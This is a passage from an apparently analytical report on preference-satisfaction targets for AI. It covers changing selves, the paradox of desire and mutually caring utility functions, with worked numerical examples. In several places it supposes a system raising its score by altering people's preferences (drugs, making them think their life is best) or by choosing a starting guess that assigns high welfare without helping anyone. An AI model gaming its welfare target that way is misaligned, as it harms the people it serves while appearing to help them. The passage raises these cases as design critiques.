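The contradiction takes four steps:

1. If she lived in the village she would be neutral about it, so by World-Bound Well-Being the village life is not good for her.
2. If she lived in the city she would favour it, so by the same principle the city life is good for her.
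3. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than a life that is. So the village life is not better for her.
4. She prefers the village life whether she lives in the village (0 against −2) or in the city (8 against 6). So by Dominance the village life is better for her.

The argument uses only the signs and the order of the numbers within each row, so an 8 in one row need not mean the same as an 8 in another. It also doesn't depend on any strange preference, like Cara's desire that this very desire go unmet, because each row is an ordinary, consistent ranking. A designer could build in both principles without noticing, by scoring a system on whether users like what they get and whether it respects their comparisons.

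### Keeping both principles

Bykvist doubts that counting only idealised preferences would remove the conflict. As with Hare's test of exposure to logic and the facts, the preferences a person ends up with depend on their character, and village life and city life may produce very different characters.

A better version of the reply gives each possible self information about the others. If the bachelor learned that he wouldn't favour marriage once married, he might see no point in it. The reply works if his preference is persistence-conditional, but fails if he thinks marriage is sacred whether or not anyone enjoys it. We could guarantee agreement by defining idealised preferences as preferences for whatever is objectively desirable, but then the preferences add nothing to the facts about what is desirable, and they can't break ties between equally desirable lives. Proposals for an AI to follow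 people's "extrapolated volition" (what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer) have the same difficulty if people could develop in more than one direction.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to relativise the verdicts. Village life is better for her relative to the attitudes she would have in either place, but neither life is good for her relative to her village attitudes, and both are good relative to her city attitudes. These judgements are consistent, but we wanted an unrelativised answer about which life is better for her. In the career example, even the ranking depends on which attitudes we use. That example is also a case of normative ambiguity, since no option is best by every set of preferences she could come to have.

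We might instead judge both lives by the preferences she actually ends up with. The better life is then whichever one she leads, in Oxford or in Sweden. Bykvist objects that a life could then be better for her even though it would not be better for her to lead it. The standard also can't help her decide, because she would have to know what she will do before she could work out what she should do, and by then she would have nothing left to decide.

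One could also require that an option be *ratifiable*, meaning that it would still be at least as good as the alternatives if she took it. This seems sensible, since it is odd to recommend something that stops being best as soon as she follows the recommendation. But both of the philosopher's options are ratifiable, so the requirement rules out neither. It rules out both of the bachelor's, although we would like to say that he has a right option. Their situations resemble the last two rows of Mira's table, since the philosopher has two fixed points and the bachelor has none.

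Rabinowicz avoids this shifting by using actual-world preferences. Bykvist replies that this gives no way to compare two possible lives for a child nobody ever conceives, since that child has no preferences in the actual world. It also means judging a person's other possible lives by her actual preferences, however much her personality would differ in them. This is a real drawback, because people often adopt a preference-based theory to get a standard that adapts to the person.

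### Giving one of them up

Economists would probably keep Dominance and drop World-Bound Well-Being, since they tend to regard comparisons as the only meaningful data. But suppose a woman would feel −20 about both life A and life B if she led A, and 20 about both if she led B. She would be indifferent between them whichever she led, so comparisons alone make the lives equally good, even though she would hate A if she led it and love B if she led it.

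Dominance also causes trouble without any help from World-Bound Well-Being. Suppose someone can live in Athens, Berlin or Cairo:

| If she lives in | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Athens | Cairo, then Athens, then Berlin |
| Berlin | Athens, then Berlin, then Cairo |
| Cairo | Berlin, then Cairo, then Athens |

She prefers Athens to Berlin whether she lives in Athens or Berlin, so Dominance implies that Athens is better. For the same reason, Berlin is better than Cairo, and Cairo is better than Athens. These verdicts are circular even though none of her rankings is, so according to Dominance, none of the three lives is best.

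Adding up the numbers in each column would give every life a definite score. Bykvist objects that attitudes in irrelevant lives can then determine the result. Suppose that in both the village and the city a woman would feel 0 about village life and 20 about city life. The city wins by 40 to 0. Now add a life at sea, in which she would feel 50 about the village and 5 about the city. The village now wins by 50 to 45, because of attitudes she would have only at sea, which is not one of the two lives being compared.

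We might also penalise regret. If she would feel 10 about the city while living there but 20 about the village, we could subtract the difference from the city's score, reducing it to 0. Bykvist argues that this counts her regret twice, since her attitude to her life as a whole already includes how she feels about any regrets in it. The penalty can also make a life someone loves count as bad. If a woman feels 20 about her life and 100 about some blissful alternative, her life scores 20 − 80 = −60, even if nobody could bring the alternative about.

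Bykvist's own solution is to compare the numbers on the grid's diagonal, from top left to bottom right, which show the person's attitude to each life while leading it. The philosopher should go to Sweden, since 8 is more than 0, and the bachelor should stay single, since 6 is more than −2. In the village example, the city is better by 6 to 0, a verdict that satisfies World-Bound Well-Being and violates Dominance. These scores don't depend on which life the person ends up leading, so she can use them to decide. *Prudence for Changing Selves* applies the same idea to what it is prudent to do, so how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant.

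The rule needs a way to compare how strongly different possible selves hold their attitudes. Bykvist thinks this is no harder than understanding the claim that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. We can also compare how strongly each self prefers her own life to something she is indifferent to. Even if such comparisons proved impossible, we could still apply the rule using only whether each attitude is positive or negative, and so choose a life she would favour over one she would hate.

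### What the diagonal rule permits

A system using this rule could move the woman to the city even though she would prefer the village wherever she lived. This is easier to accept if she really would be indifferent to village life, but the rule could also favor the city because living there would make her more enthusiastic about everything. A drug with the same effect would score equally well. The case that seems to show that comparisons aren't enough, in which she feels −20 about both lives or 20 about both, could easily describe the effect of an antidepressant.

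More generally, the rule permits changing people so that they favour what they get. Suppose a tenant feels −6 about life in her damp flat and would feel 4 about life there after repairs. A drug could make her feel 9 about life in the damp flat. Under the rule, the drug is better than the repairs, by 9 to 4. She may be horrified by this prospect, at a strength of −50, but the rule excludes this number because it reflects her attitudes in the life without the drug. The rule is a version of the standard that judges each outcome by the wants people have in it. That standard also favoured giving Ann a drug to make her care about the number of fish in the Amazon.

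Bykvist partly answers this by assuming that the attitudes in the grid are rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude attitudes produced by a drug. He also says that his solution doesn't deal with the creation and satisfaction of new preferences. But if the autonomy requirement excludes the drug, the designer needs a theory of autonomy that distinguishes the drug from the slow influence of friends, work and surroundings, which can change people just as much.

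A person's preferences also tend to drift towards what she is likely to get, without anybody planning it. The diagonal rule handles part of this bias well. If the tenant got used to the damp and came to prefer her flat as it was, a system that asked her to compare the options would leave the flat unrepaired. The diagonal rule ignores that comparison and still favours repairs if she would feel 2 about the damp flat after getting used to it and 4 about the repaired flat while living in it. However, the rule counts her adaptation as a gain from −6 to 2, so a landlord could exploit it by getting her to accept the damp if that cost less than repairs.

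This bias is hard to correct for on the grounds that it's irrational. *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (2015) argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, and that it can't plausibly be called irrational on theories that treat the rationality of preferences as subjective. Someone who would rather keep her own battered violin than swap it for a slightly better one doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

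Being glad afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she won't wish she had waited and had a different one. Suppose she would then feel 60 about her life and 50 about the life with the other child, whereas if she waited she would feel 80 about her life and 20 about the alternative. She will be glad of either choice, so gladness can't settle the matter. The diagonal rule tells her to wait, by 80 to 60. (This concerns only her own welfare, and the child's prospects are a further reason to wait.)

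The rule does less well with Pettigrew's novelist, Cheragh. If she writes the novel she has been planning for five years, her literary standards will rise and she will think it falls short. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she'll wish she had written it. Suppose she would rate her life 3 after writing the novel and 6 without it. Under the rule, she shouldn't write the novel, and most people should avoid an education that would make them harder to please. Cheragh may reasonably think that better judgement is worth some disappointment. If she still thinks so after writing the book, she should rate that life higher than 3, but perhaps not higher than 6.

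### Caring about which preferences one has

Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while the person's way of evaluating things stays fixed, from extended preferences, which also compare ways of evaluating. Two gourmands may enjoy the same dishes, and so have the same limited preferences about food, but differ in their extended preferences because only one of them would give up a taste for fine dining to gain a taste for music.

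Changes in limited preferences alone are fairly harmless. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who expects to want fish on her birthday but by then wants steak. Both before and after the change, she ranks every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it gives, so we can use this unchanged extended preference to evaluate all of them. Evaluating outcomes is harder when the extended preferences change.

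Voorhoeve's example is Paul, an artist who might become a banker. Paul thinks the best life is being a successful artist with an artist's preferences, which he scores 1, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences, which he scores 0. He scores other lives by comparing them with gambles between these two. He gives 0.8 to his present life as a struggling artist with an artist's preferences, and 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences. But if he became that banker, he would think his life the best possible and give it 1.

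Under the diagonal rule, which Bykvist accepts, we judge each life by the preferences Paul has in it. Becoming a banker then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, though Paul now disagrees. The rule favours turning him into a contented banker over helping him remain someone who loves art. Voorhoeve thinks this neglects an important interest. Being committed to ending world poverty involves wanting to keep caring about it, and loving someone involves being ready to keep that love alive. A person who ranked possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy could have no such commitments, yet the diagonal rule gives everyone the advice that would suit such a person.

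Judging every life by Paul's present preferences respects his commitment to art and can still favor changes in what he values. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, so spending time with a more frivolous friend is an improvement by his present extended preferences. But suppose Paul becomes a banker anyway, without coercion or manipulation, and someone offers to turn him back into an artist. Accepting would make him better off by the preferences he started with but worse off by the ones he has now. A system that still used the old preferences would be judging him by values he no longer holds.

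Voorhoeve concludes that any measure of preference satisfaction will have one of these drawbacks or some mixture of them. I think the diagonal rule has a further problem. In his numbers, the favourite life under each set of preferences scores 1, so a system could give anyone the maximum score by making them think their current life is the best possible, without improving their circumstances.

### Weighing the selves against each other

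Pettigrew came to the problem when he spent a long time undecided about adopting a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends, and he thought the same might happen to him. He proposes a compromise in which a person combines her present beliefs about what is likely to happen with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes this as treating himself as a collective of selves with different values.

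Leaving past selves aside, we can apply such an average to Paul:

| Weight on his present self | Remain a struggling artist | Become a successful banker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the diagonal rule) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 (present preferences only) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Banking wins only if the present self has less than 2/7 of the weight. A similar average could favor Cheragh writing her novel. If her present self rates writing it 8 and not writing it 6, writing wins as long as that self has more than 60% of the weight.

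This gives people some protection against a system that would change them rather than help them, but the protection is weakest for those who are worst off. Suppose the system can turn someone into a person who rates their new life 1, although their present self rates it 0. If their present life scores 0.8, a 20% weight on the present self is enough to remove any gain from the change. If it scores 0.4, the weight has to be 60%.

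The comparison with a collective is also imperfect, because a committee usually has the same members whichever motion it passes, whereas Paul's choice determines whether the banker will ever exist. In the table, the banker judges only the life in which he exists. If he also judged Paul's life as an artist, Bykvist's objection to adding up columns would apply to the average, because attitudes Paul never has would affect how well his life goes.

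The weights also shift over time, because the present self changes. With half the weight on his present self, Paul should stay an artist, which scores 0.8 against 0.65 for becoming a banker. But if his friends gradually turn him into a banker, the banker becomes the present self. Suppose the banker gives 0.1 to life as a struggling artist. Going back would then score 0.45, the average of 0.1 and 0.8, against 1 for staying in the bank. The same rule therefore counts against making the change beforehand and against reversing it afterwards, so a system that can get the change made early would have little reason under the rule to undo it later.

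Giving weight to past selves would reduce this advantage. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of preferences by how long the person holds it. If Paul spends thirty years with an artist's preferences and ten with a banker's, remaining a banker scores 0.475 and going back to art scores 0.625. The weighted average is therefore higher if he takes evening classes to revive his love of art, even though he sees no value in them as a banker.

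## Preferences about one's own welfare or satisfaction

People have preferences about how well off they and others are. A guilty man may want his own life to go badly, and a mother may want her son's life to go well. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences would use these preferences to calculate the welfare they are about, so the calculation can be circular.

### The paradox of desire

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes a case where the circularity cannot be resolved. Suppose Sam wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather, and gets so little of this that these desires contribute −6 to his welfare. (Frustrated desires subtract from welfare in the examples below.) He also wants, with strength 10, to be badly off, meaning to have welfare below zero. He wants this for its own sake, not because he thinks he deserves it.

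- If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4. Then he isn't badly off, so the desire is frustrated.
- If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16. Then he is badly off, so the desire is satisfied.

Each assumption implies its own falsehood, so the target gives Sam no welfare level. Cara's desire that this very desire go unmet had the same effect, but it is easy to dismiss as a trick because it is about nothing except itself. Sam's desire is about his welfare, and it becomes circular only because the target defines his welfare by what he wants. A hedonist, who measures welfare by pleasure, would see nothing incoherent in it.

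Whether the contradiction arises depends on how the rest of Sam's life is going:

| Contribution of his other desires | Welfare if the desire to be badly off is satisfied | Welfare if it is frustrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 (badly off, as assumed) | −30 (badly off, so not frustrated) | satisfied, welfare −10 |
| −6 | 4 (not badly off) | −16 (badly off) | contradiction |
| 20 | 30 (not badly off) | 10 (not badly off, as assumed) | frustrated, welfare 10 |

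If the desire has a strength of 10, the contradiction arises whenever the other desires contribute at least −10 but less than 10. It therefore affects people whose lives are middling, and a stronger desire widens the range. Leaving frustrated desires out of the score wouldn't remove the contradiction. If "badly off" meant scoring below 5 under that rule, and Sam's other desires contributed 3, he would score 13 with the desire satisfied and 3 with it frustrated.

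Fred Feldman seems to have been the first to raise the paradox in print, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends desire theories against a different objection, that getting what you want can't be good for you if you want to be badly off. His example is a man who feels guilty about past crimes, takes an arduous and boring job as punishment, and is miserable in it. Heathwood replies that satisfying the man's desire is a small good for him, which his daily frustrations must outweigh, since otherwise he wouldn't be badly off. This reply works for the case in the first row of the table. Heathwood then asks what happens if the desire is stronger than the frustrations, which is the case in the second row.

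Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, showed that the problem also arises for theories other than desire theories. Suppose a pleasure is worth twice as much when the thing it is taken in is true. Epimenides takes a pleasure of degree 10 in his life being bad, and his only other experience is a pain worth −15. If his life is bad, the pleasure counts for 20 and his life scores 5, which makes it good. If his life is good, the pleasure counts for 10 and his life scores −5, which makes it bad. The same thing can happen if true beliefs add to welfare and someone believes his life is going badly. In both cases, a person's welfare depends on whether his attitudes match the facts, including facts about his own welfare.

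### Versions with two people, two days and the opposite wish

Two people's desires can jointly produce the contradiction even if neither person has a desire about herself. *The liar paradox and desire* (Pruss 2009) gives a case in which Malefa's only desire is that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied, and Bonnie's only desire is that all of Malefa's be satisfied. If Malefa gets what she wants, Bonnie doesn't, so Malefa doesn't either. If Malefa doesn't get what she wants, Bonnie does, so Malefa does too. Pruss adds that they could have other desires, so long as each woman's *strongest* desire is about the other's strongest desire. Skow gives a version about welfare, in which one person wants a second to be well off and the second wants the first to be badly off.

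Bradley gets the same result with one person on two days. Suppose the person has only one desire each day. On Tuesday he wants his life not to go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he wants it to have gone well on Tuesday. If Tuesday's desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well and Wednesday doesn't. But then Wednesday's desire is frustrated, so Tuesday didn't go well. If Tuesday's desire is frustrated, Tuesday doesn't go well and Wednesday does. But then Wednesday's desire is satisfied, so Tuesday did go well.

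Now suppose Sam wants, with the same strength of 10, to be *well* off. If the desire is satisfied, his welfare is 4 and he is well off. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −16 and he isn't. Both answers are consistent, so the verdict is ungrounded, as it was for Dev, but here the two possible welfare levels are 20 points apart. This wish is much more common than Sam's original one. Skow discusses someone who has no other desire, and compares his case to the sentence "This sentence is true", which we can consistently call true or false. Skow doesn't think a theory of welfare has to settle how well off this person is, since there may be no fact about it. But he notes that anyone using the theory to evaluate whole outcomes will need a number. A system choosing between helping Sam and helping his neighbour will need one too.

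### Denying that anyone has such desires

Pruss lists three assumptions behind the contradiction: that both people can have the desires described, that a desire is satisfied exactly when the thing desired is the case, and that classical logic applies. Most replies reject the first assumption or limit which desires count.

Heathwood argues that the paradox is a problem for everyone, whatever their theory of welfare. Suppose Sam wants his balance of satisfaction over frustration to be negative. The same arithmetic leads to a contradiction without any assumption about welfare. One response is that the contradiction shows that nobody can have this desire. Heathwood compares this response to some common treatments of the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). He thinks the right response, whatever it is, will also resolve the paradox about the desire to be badly off.

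Bradley answers that a desire to have one's desires frustrated on balance may turn out to be impossible, but a desire for one's life to go badly looks possible to anyone who doesn't already accept a desire theory. So the theory still has a problem that its rivals don't. This seems right, at least as an objection to a theory of welfare. It matters less for a machine whose score simply is a balance of satisfaction, because its users can have views about the score, as Heathwood's version requires.

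Skow makes the best case he can for denying that Sam has the desire, then rejects it. Robert Stalnaker held, roughly, that to want something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. On this view, a desire sorts possible situations into desired and undesired ones. If a desire theory is true, Sam's situations can't be sorted consistently, so he doesn't have the desire. He may sincerely say he does, perhaps because he has paid a hypnotist to implant it, but he actually wants something similar, such as that none of his first-order desires be satisfied.

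This becomes strange when circumstances change. Suppose Sam wants peanuts with strength 20 and is eating some. His desire to be badly off is frustrated, his welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his appetite fades. Once its strength drops below 10, the contradiction appears, so he must then stop wanting to be badly off, although all he would notice is that he is less keen on peanuts. Holding that nobody ever wants to be badly off would avoid this, but that is hard to maintain about a man Skow imagines. The man has some philosophical training and is sitting in a bar, full of self-loathing. He says that he understands the concept of welfare, has no idea which theory of it is right, and wants his own to be negative.

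Denial is even harder to believe in the two-person cases. *Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak 2018) uses almost the same pair as Pruss. Whenever Bonnie reaches for something, Malefa swats it away, and when Bonnie applies for a job, Malefa destroys the application. To predict what Malefa will do, we have to suppose that she wants Bonnie not to get whatever Bonnie wants. If we suppose only that she wants Bonnie not to have ice cream today, we can't predict what she will do when Bonnie wants macaroons tomorrow.

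Someone might reply that Malefa can have this desire except when Bonnie's desires make it paradoxical. Suppose Bonnie's strongest desire is for her friend Monika to get a job, which creates no paradox. Then Bonnie forgets about Monika and hopes that Malefa gets whatever she wants most. If the reply is right, either Malefa has just lost a desire without anything changing in her, or Bonnie has failed to form one that she could have formed if Malefa had wanted a glass of wine. Jerzak accepts that what people are thinking about can depend on their surroundings, as when a patient's beliefs about arthritis depend partly on what doctors mean by the word. But the patient's deference to doctors explains that dependence, and there seems to be no similar explanation here.

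Denial also does little to help a designer, because a system that works from stated preferences will still receive Sam's statement and have to handle it. It could score the nearby desire instead, which would be consistent, but Sam would say it had misunderstood him.

Wall (2012), in *A Moorean paradox of desire*, reaches a milder conclusion about a related desire, the desire to have a frustrated desire. Wall argues that this desire is irrational, for reasons similar to those that make it irrational to believe "it is raining and I do not believe that it is raining." But people do have irrational desires, so this conclusion would help an AI only if the preferences it aims to satisfy excluded them.

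### Counting only some desires

One way to leave them out is to count only desires for things worth wanting. A bad life doesn't seem worth wanting, so Sam's desire would count for nothing. Bradley's counterexample is Jeff, who has done some terrible things and has a strong but intermittent sense of justice. On reflection, Jeff wants his life to go badly. We might think better of him for this than if he still wanted a satisfied life, and what he wants isn't obviously unworthy.

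A defender could say that Jeff wants a bad life only for the sake of justice, and that only things wanted for their own sake count toward welfare. Bradley replies that this moves the paradox to Jeff's desire for justice. If Jeff's life goes badly, justice is done, so that desire is satisfied. If the desire is strong enough, his life no longer goes badly.

Idealised preferences face a similar difficulty. Skow notes that the paradox doesn't seem to arise for a theory that counts only these, because Sam might not want to be badly off if he were thinking clearly. He might not, but Jeff came to want it *by* reflecting. The two-person cases are worse, since Malefa could know everything about Bonnie, think with perfect clarity and still wish her ill. Someone would have to show that idealisation removes every paradoxical combination of desires, and the usual conditions of information and calm don't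 guarantee it. (Skow and Heathwood don't take this way out in any case, because they think the standard arguments for idealising fail. Someone who is thirsty and wants to drink from a polluted river doesn't need an idealised desire to explain the mistake. Quenching the thirst is good for him, and the sickness that follows is worse.)

Another proposal is to count only first-order desires, which would exclude Sam's desire by definition. Bradley objects that this rule would exclude too much. If a smoker wants to be rid of the desire to smoke and succeeds, a desire theorist should say that her life has gone better. The same goes for someone who talks herself out of most of her desires after reading Epicurus, regrets it, and gets some of them back. Ignoring such desires only to avoid a paradox would be ad hoc. Also, if someone who has never heard of desire theories wants a bad life, it is unclear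 that this is a desire *about desires*, so the rule has to mention welfare separately.

A ban on desires about one's life as a whole could be modeled on Bertrand Russell's rule that whatever involves all of a collection must not belong to it. Such a ban fails because it would still allow the desires in Bradley's example of Tuesday and Wednesday, each of which is about a single day.

### Giving up classical logic

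Jerzak accepts that Malefa and Bonnie have these desires but rejects Pruss's third assumption. On his view, it is indeterminate whether Malefa gets what she wants. It is still true that she gets it if and only if Bonnie doesn't, and that Bonnie gets what she wants if and only if Malefa does. The argument fails at the step where we suppose that Malefa gets what she wants, derive a contradiction, and conclude that she doesn't. That step is valid only for claims that are determinately true or false.

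This view is attractive partly because the same change in logic would also deal with the liar paradox. Bradley had doubted that solutions to that paradox would carry over to welfare. For example, some philosophers have held that the liar sentence is false because every sentence implicitly asserts its own truth, so the liar sentence contradicts itself. To adapt this solution to welfare, we would have to show that wanting a bad life involves wanting a good one. Jerzak's solution avoids this problem because it concerns the reasoning rather than the content of the desire.

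However, an AI's target has to express satisfaction as a number. If it is indeterminate whether Sam's desire is satisfied, it is also indeterminate whether to add 10 or subtract 10. Jerzak may have found the right logic for describing Sam, but an AI would still be unable to compare helping him with helping someone else.

### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow rejects the remaining assumption, that a desire is satisfied if its object is the case and otherwise frustrated. There are independent reasons to doubt it. In an example Jerzak mentions, John wants a beer and drinks one that is poisoned. He drank a beer, but it is odd to say that he got what he wanted. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting What You Want* that wanting something does not always involve a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where that thing is true.

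Skow proposes that at least some desires are satisfied to a degree, from 1 (completely satisfied) down to −1 (completely frustrated). A desire contributes its strength multiplied by this degree, so a desire of strength 10 satisfied to degree 0.3 adds 3.

To apply this to Sam, we need to know how the degree depends on his welfare, W. Skow starts with the simplest possibility. Assume that nobody's welfare at a given moment can be higher than some number M or lower than −M. Sam's desire to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M, and the degree falls in a straight line between them, so it equals −W/M. His welfare therefore has to satisfy

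W = −6 − 10W/M.

Collecting the W terms gives W(1 + 10/M) = −6, so W = −6M/(M + 10). If M is 100, Sam's welfare is −600/110, or about −5.45. His desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.055, which adds about 0.55 to the −6 from his other desires. This is a fixed point because assuming a welfare of −5.45 gives a score of −5.45.

Neither the straight line nor the limits on welfare are needed. The degree always lies between −1 and 1, so the computed score always lies between −16 and 4. The computed score is therefore at least as high as the assumed welfare when we assume −16, and at most as high when we assume 4. If the degree changes continuously as the assumed welfare rises from −16 to 4, so does the computed score, and the two must be equal somewhere in that range. In Sam's case they are equal at only one point, because the computed score never rises as the assumed welfare rises.

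A sharp cut-off brings the paradox back. Suppose Sam's desire is satisfied to degree 1 when his welfare is below zero and to degree −1 otherwise. His computed score is then 4 if we assume his welfare is negative and −16 if we assume it isn't, so no assumed value equals the computed score. Counting the desire as satisfied to degree 0 when his welfare isn't negative doesn't help, because the −16 becomes −6 and there is still no match.

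Skow accepts that nobody can have a desire with a sharp cut-off. This is itself a denial that certain desires exist, though a smaller one than before. He defends it by arguing that people can't tell by reflection how their desires' satisfaction varies with the facts. A man in a bad mood may feel that only learning that his welfare was negative would satisfy him, and that it would satisfy him completely. But this is about a feeling of satisfaction, which a satisfied desire needn't produce. (For those who insist that satisfaction is all or nothing, Skow offers a version in which a frustrated desire does less harm the closer it is to being satisfied. The mathematics is the same.)

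That defence concerns human psychology and doesn't extend to software. A programmer can write a rule that checks whether a user's score is below zero, and this rule has a sharp cut-off even if no human desire does.

The repair also makes Sam's welfare depend on something his words don't specify. Skow suspects that if someone wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01, her desire is satisfied to some positive degree, but he says he has no general theory of what determines the degree, or of where satisfaction turns into frustration. The cases in the following table are this report's own. In each, satisfaction falls linearly from 1 at welfare −w to −1 at welfare w and stays constant beyond those points, so the fixed point is −6w/(w + 10).

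| w | Sam's welfare | Degree to which his desire to be badly off is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.45 | 0.055 |
| 20 | −4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.59 |

Every row has exactly one consistent answer, but the answers range from −5.45 to almost zero. In the first row, Sam is badly off, as he wanted to be, yet his desire is only about 5% satisfied. He asked only for a welfare below zero, so a steeper slope fits his words better. But however steep the slope is, his desire never becomes 60% satisfied, because satisfying it that much would make him too well off to satisfy it. The contradiction is gone, but someone has to choose the slope, and that choice matters if Sam's welfare is compared with anyone else's.

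### Finding the fixed point

A program also has to find the answer. The obvious method is to start with a guess, compute the score, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Two more examples, made up for this report, show that this method can go wrong.

In the third row of the table, w is 2 and the fixed point is −1. If the program starts at 0, Sam's desire is satisfied to degree 0 and the score is −6. At −6 the desire is completely satisfied, so the score becomes 4. At 4 it is completely frustrated, so the score becomes −16, and at −16 it is completely satisfied again. The program then alternates forever between 4 and −16, the two numbers in the original paradox. A programmer watching might conclude that Sam's preferences were contradictory, although they have a solution at −1.

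The method fails in the third row because, near −1, each point of error in the guess produces five points of error in the other direction. In the first row, each point produces only a tenth of a point, so the same method gives −6, −5.4, −5.46, −5.454 and soon settles. The program can still approach −1 in the third row if it moves only a tenth of the way from each guess to the computed score, which gives −0.6, −0.84, −0.936 and so on.

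Now suppose someone has a single desire, of strength 10, to be *well* off. The scale is reversed, so the desire's satisfaction rises from −1 at a welfare of −2 to 1 at a welfare of 2, and stays constant outside that range. There are three fixed points: 10, where the desire is completely satisfied and contributes 10; −10, where it is completely frustrated and contributes −10; and 0, where it is neither and contributes nothing. Skow suspected from symmetry that 0 would be a consistent answer in such a case, but left open whether there would be others.

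Repeated computation does settle on a value here, but which value depends on the starting guess. From 0.1 it goes to 0.5, 2.5 and then 10, and from −0.1 it ends at −10. An assistant that could pick its own starting guess could therefore assign this person a welfare of 10 without doing anything for her.

A gentler slope removes the extra fixed points. If satisfaction rises from −1 at a welfare of −100 to 1 at a welfare of 100, each point of assumed welfare adds only a tenth of a point to the computed score, and 0 is the only fixed point. More generally, if any change in the assumed welfare changes the score by at most some constant fraction (less than 1) of that change, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated computation finds it. Continuity alone guarantees only that at least one exists. Degrees of satisfaction therefore remove Sam's contradiction, but a wish to be well off can still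 be ungrounded.

### When people care about each other's welfare

Economists faced the same problem in describing people who care about one another. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) supposes that each person's utility depends on what they consume and on other people's utilities, and asks when this gives everyone a definite utility.

For two people, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that before we count what Ann and Ben want for each other, Ann's life scores 6 and Ben's scores 4. Each point of Ben's welfare adds *a* points to Ann's, and each point of Ann's adds *b* points to Ben's. So

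Ann = 6 + *a* × Ben, and Ben = 4 + *b* × Ann.

Putting the second equation into the first gives Ann = (6 + 4*a*)/(1 − *ab*), and in the same way Ben = (4 + 6*b*)/(1 − *ab*). Negative weights represent ill will. The cases below are this report's own:

| *a* | *b* | Ann | Ben | What happens if we keep recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.67 | 9.33 | settles |
| 1 | 1 | no solution | no solution | grows without limit |
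| 2 | 2 | −4.67 | −5.33 | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.4 | 0.8 | settles |
| 2 | −2 | 2.8 | −1.6 | swings more and more widely |

There is a single finite solution whenever *ab* isn't exactly 1, but some solutions are absurd. In the third row, Ann and Ben both have good lives and care a great deal about each other, yet both are badly off. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) quotes the economist David Pearce on a case like this. If Ann loses a point, we would expect Ben to lose 2, then Ann another 4, and so on without end. But according to the formula, taking a point from Ann makes her better off by a third of a point and Ben by two thirds. The solution is consistent, but Ann and Ben would never reach it by reacting to each other.

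The sensible cases are those where *ab* lies between −1 and 1, so that each round of reactions is smaller than the last. Bergstrom shows how to study well-behaved systems of any size with the theory of "dominant-diagonal" matrices. For this kind of equation, a matrix is dominant-diagonal roughly when each person gives other people's welfare less total weight than their own, if necessary after a change of units. With more people, the individual weights have to be smaller. Suppose six housemates have lives that score 4 each, and each gives the other five a weight of 0.1. Then everyone's welfare is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. If the weights are 0.3 instead, it is 4/(1 − 1.5) = −8.

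The fourth row is a version of Skow's two-person case, in which Ann wishes Ben well and Ben wishes her ill. It has an ordinary solution because each person's welfare now varies continuously with the other's. The contradiction came from combining opposed wishes with all-or-nothing satisfaction, not from ill will alone.

Capping the effect of each desire, as Skow's degrees do, prevents welfare from growing without limit. If satisfaction is also continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution for any number of people, but there may be several. Ray and Vohra give an example in which each of two people has a utility equal to the square root of the other's, so both could be at 0 or both at 1. Two people's love for each other therefore doesn't determine whether they are happy or unhappy together.

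Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and can't explode. This is guaranteed if utilities are bounded and the chain of concern never loops back. If Ann cares about Ben, Ben cares about Carl, and Carl cares about neither, we can work out Carl's welfare first, then Ben's and then Ann's. They also point out that incoherence can persist when the weights change slightly. *Taking into account another's preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of a "true" explosion for AIs that care about each other's utility functions as such.

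We can avoid the loop by letting people care only about the part of others' welfare that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Ray and Vohra describe a model of this kind by the economist Paul Samuelson, in which everyone has a "first-level" utility from their own consumption and a final utility that depends on everyone's first-level utilities. With weights of 0.5, Ann scores 6 + 2 = 8 and Ben scores 4 + 3 = 7. This always gives an answer, even when the weights are 2. The drawback is similar to that of counting only a person's first-order desires. If Ben is delighted that Ann is doing well, Ann can't be glad of his delight in this model.

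When *ab* is positive and less than 1, the loop only multiplies both scores by the same amount, here 4/3, so it doesn't change how Ann or Ben would rank any two outcomes. But it does change the total when a target adds up several people's welfare. Together, Ann and Ben contribute 20 with the loop, 15 without it, and 10 if the target excludes their concern for each other. The designer's choice among these totals may affect whether Carl, who lives alone next door, gets any help.

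## Preferences about how preferences should be weighed

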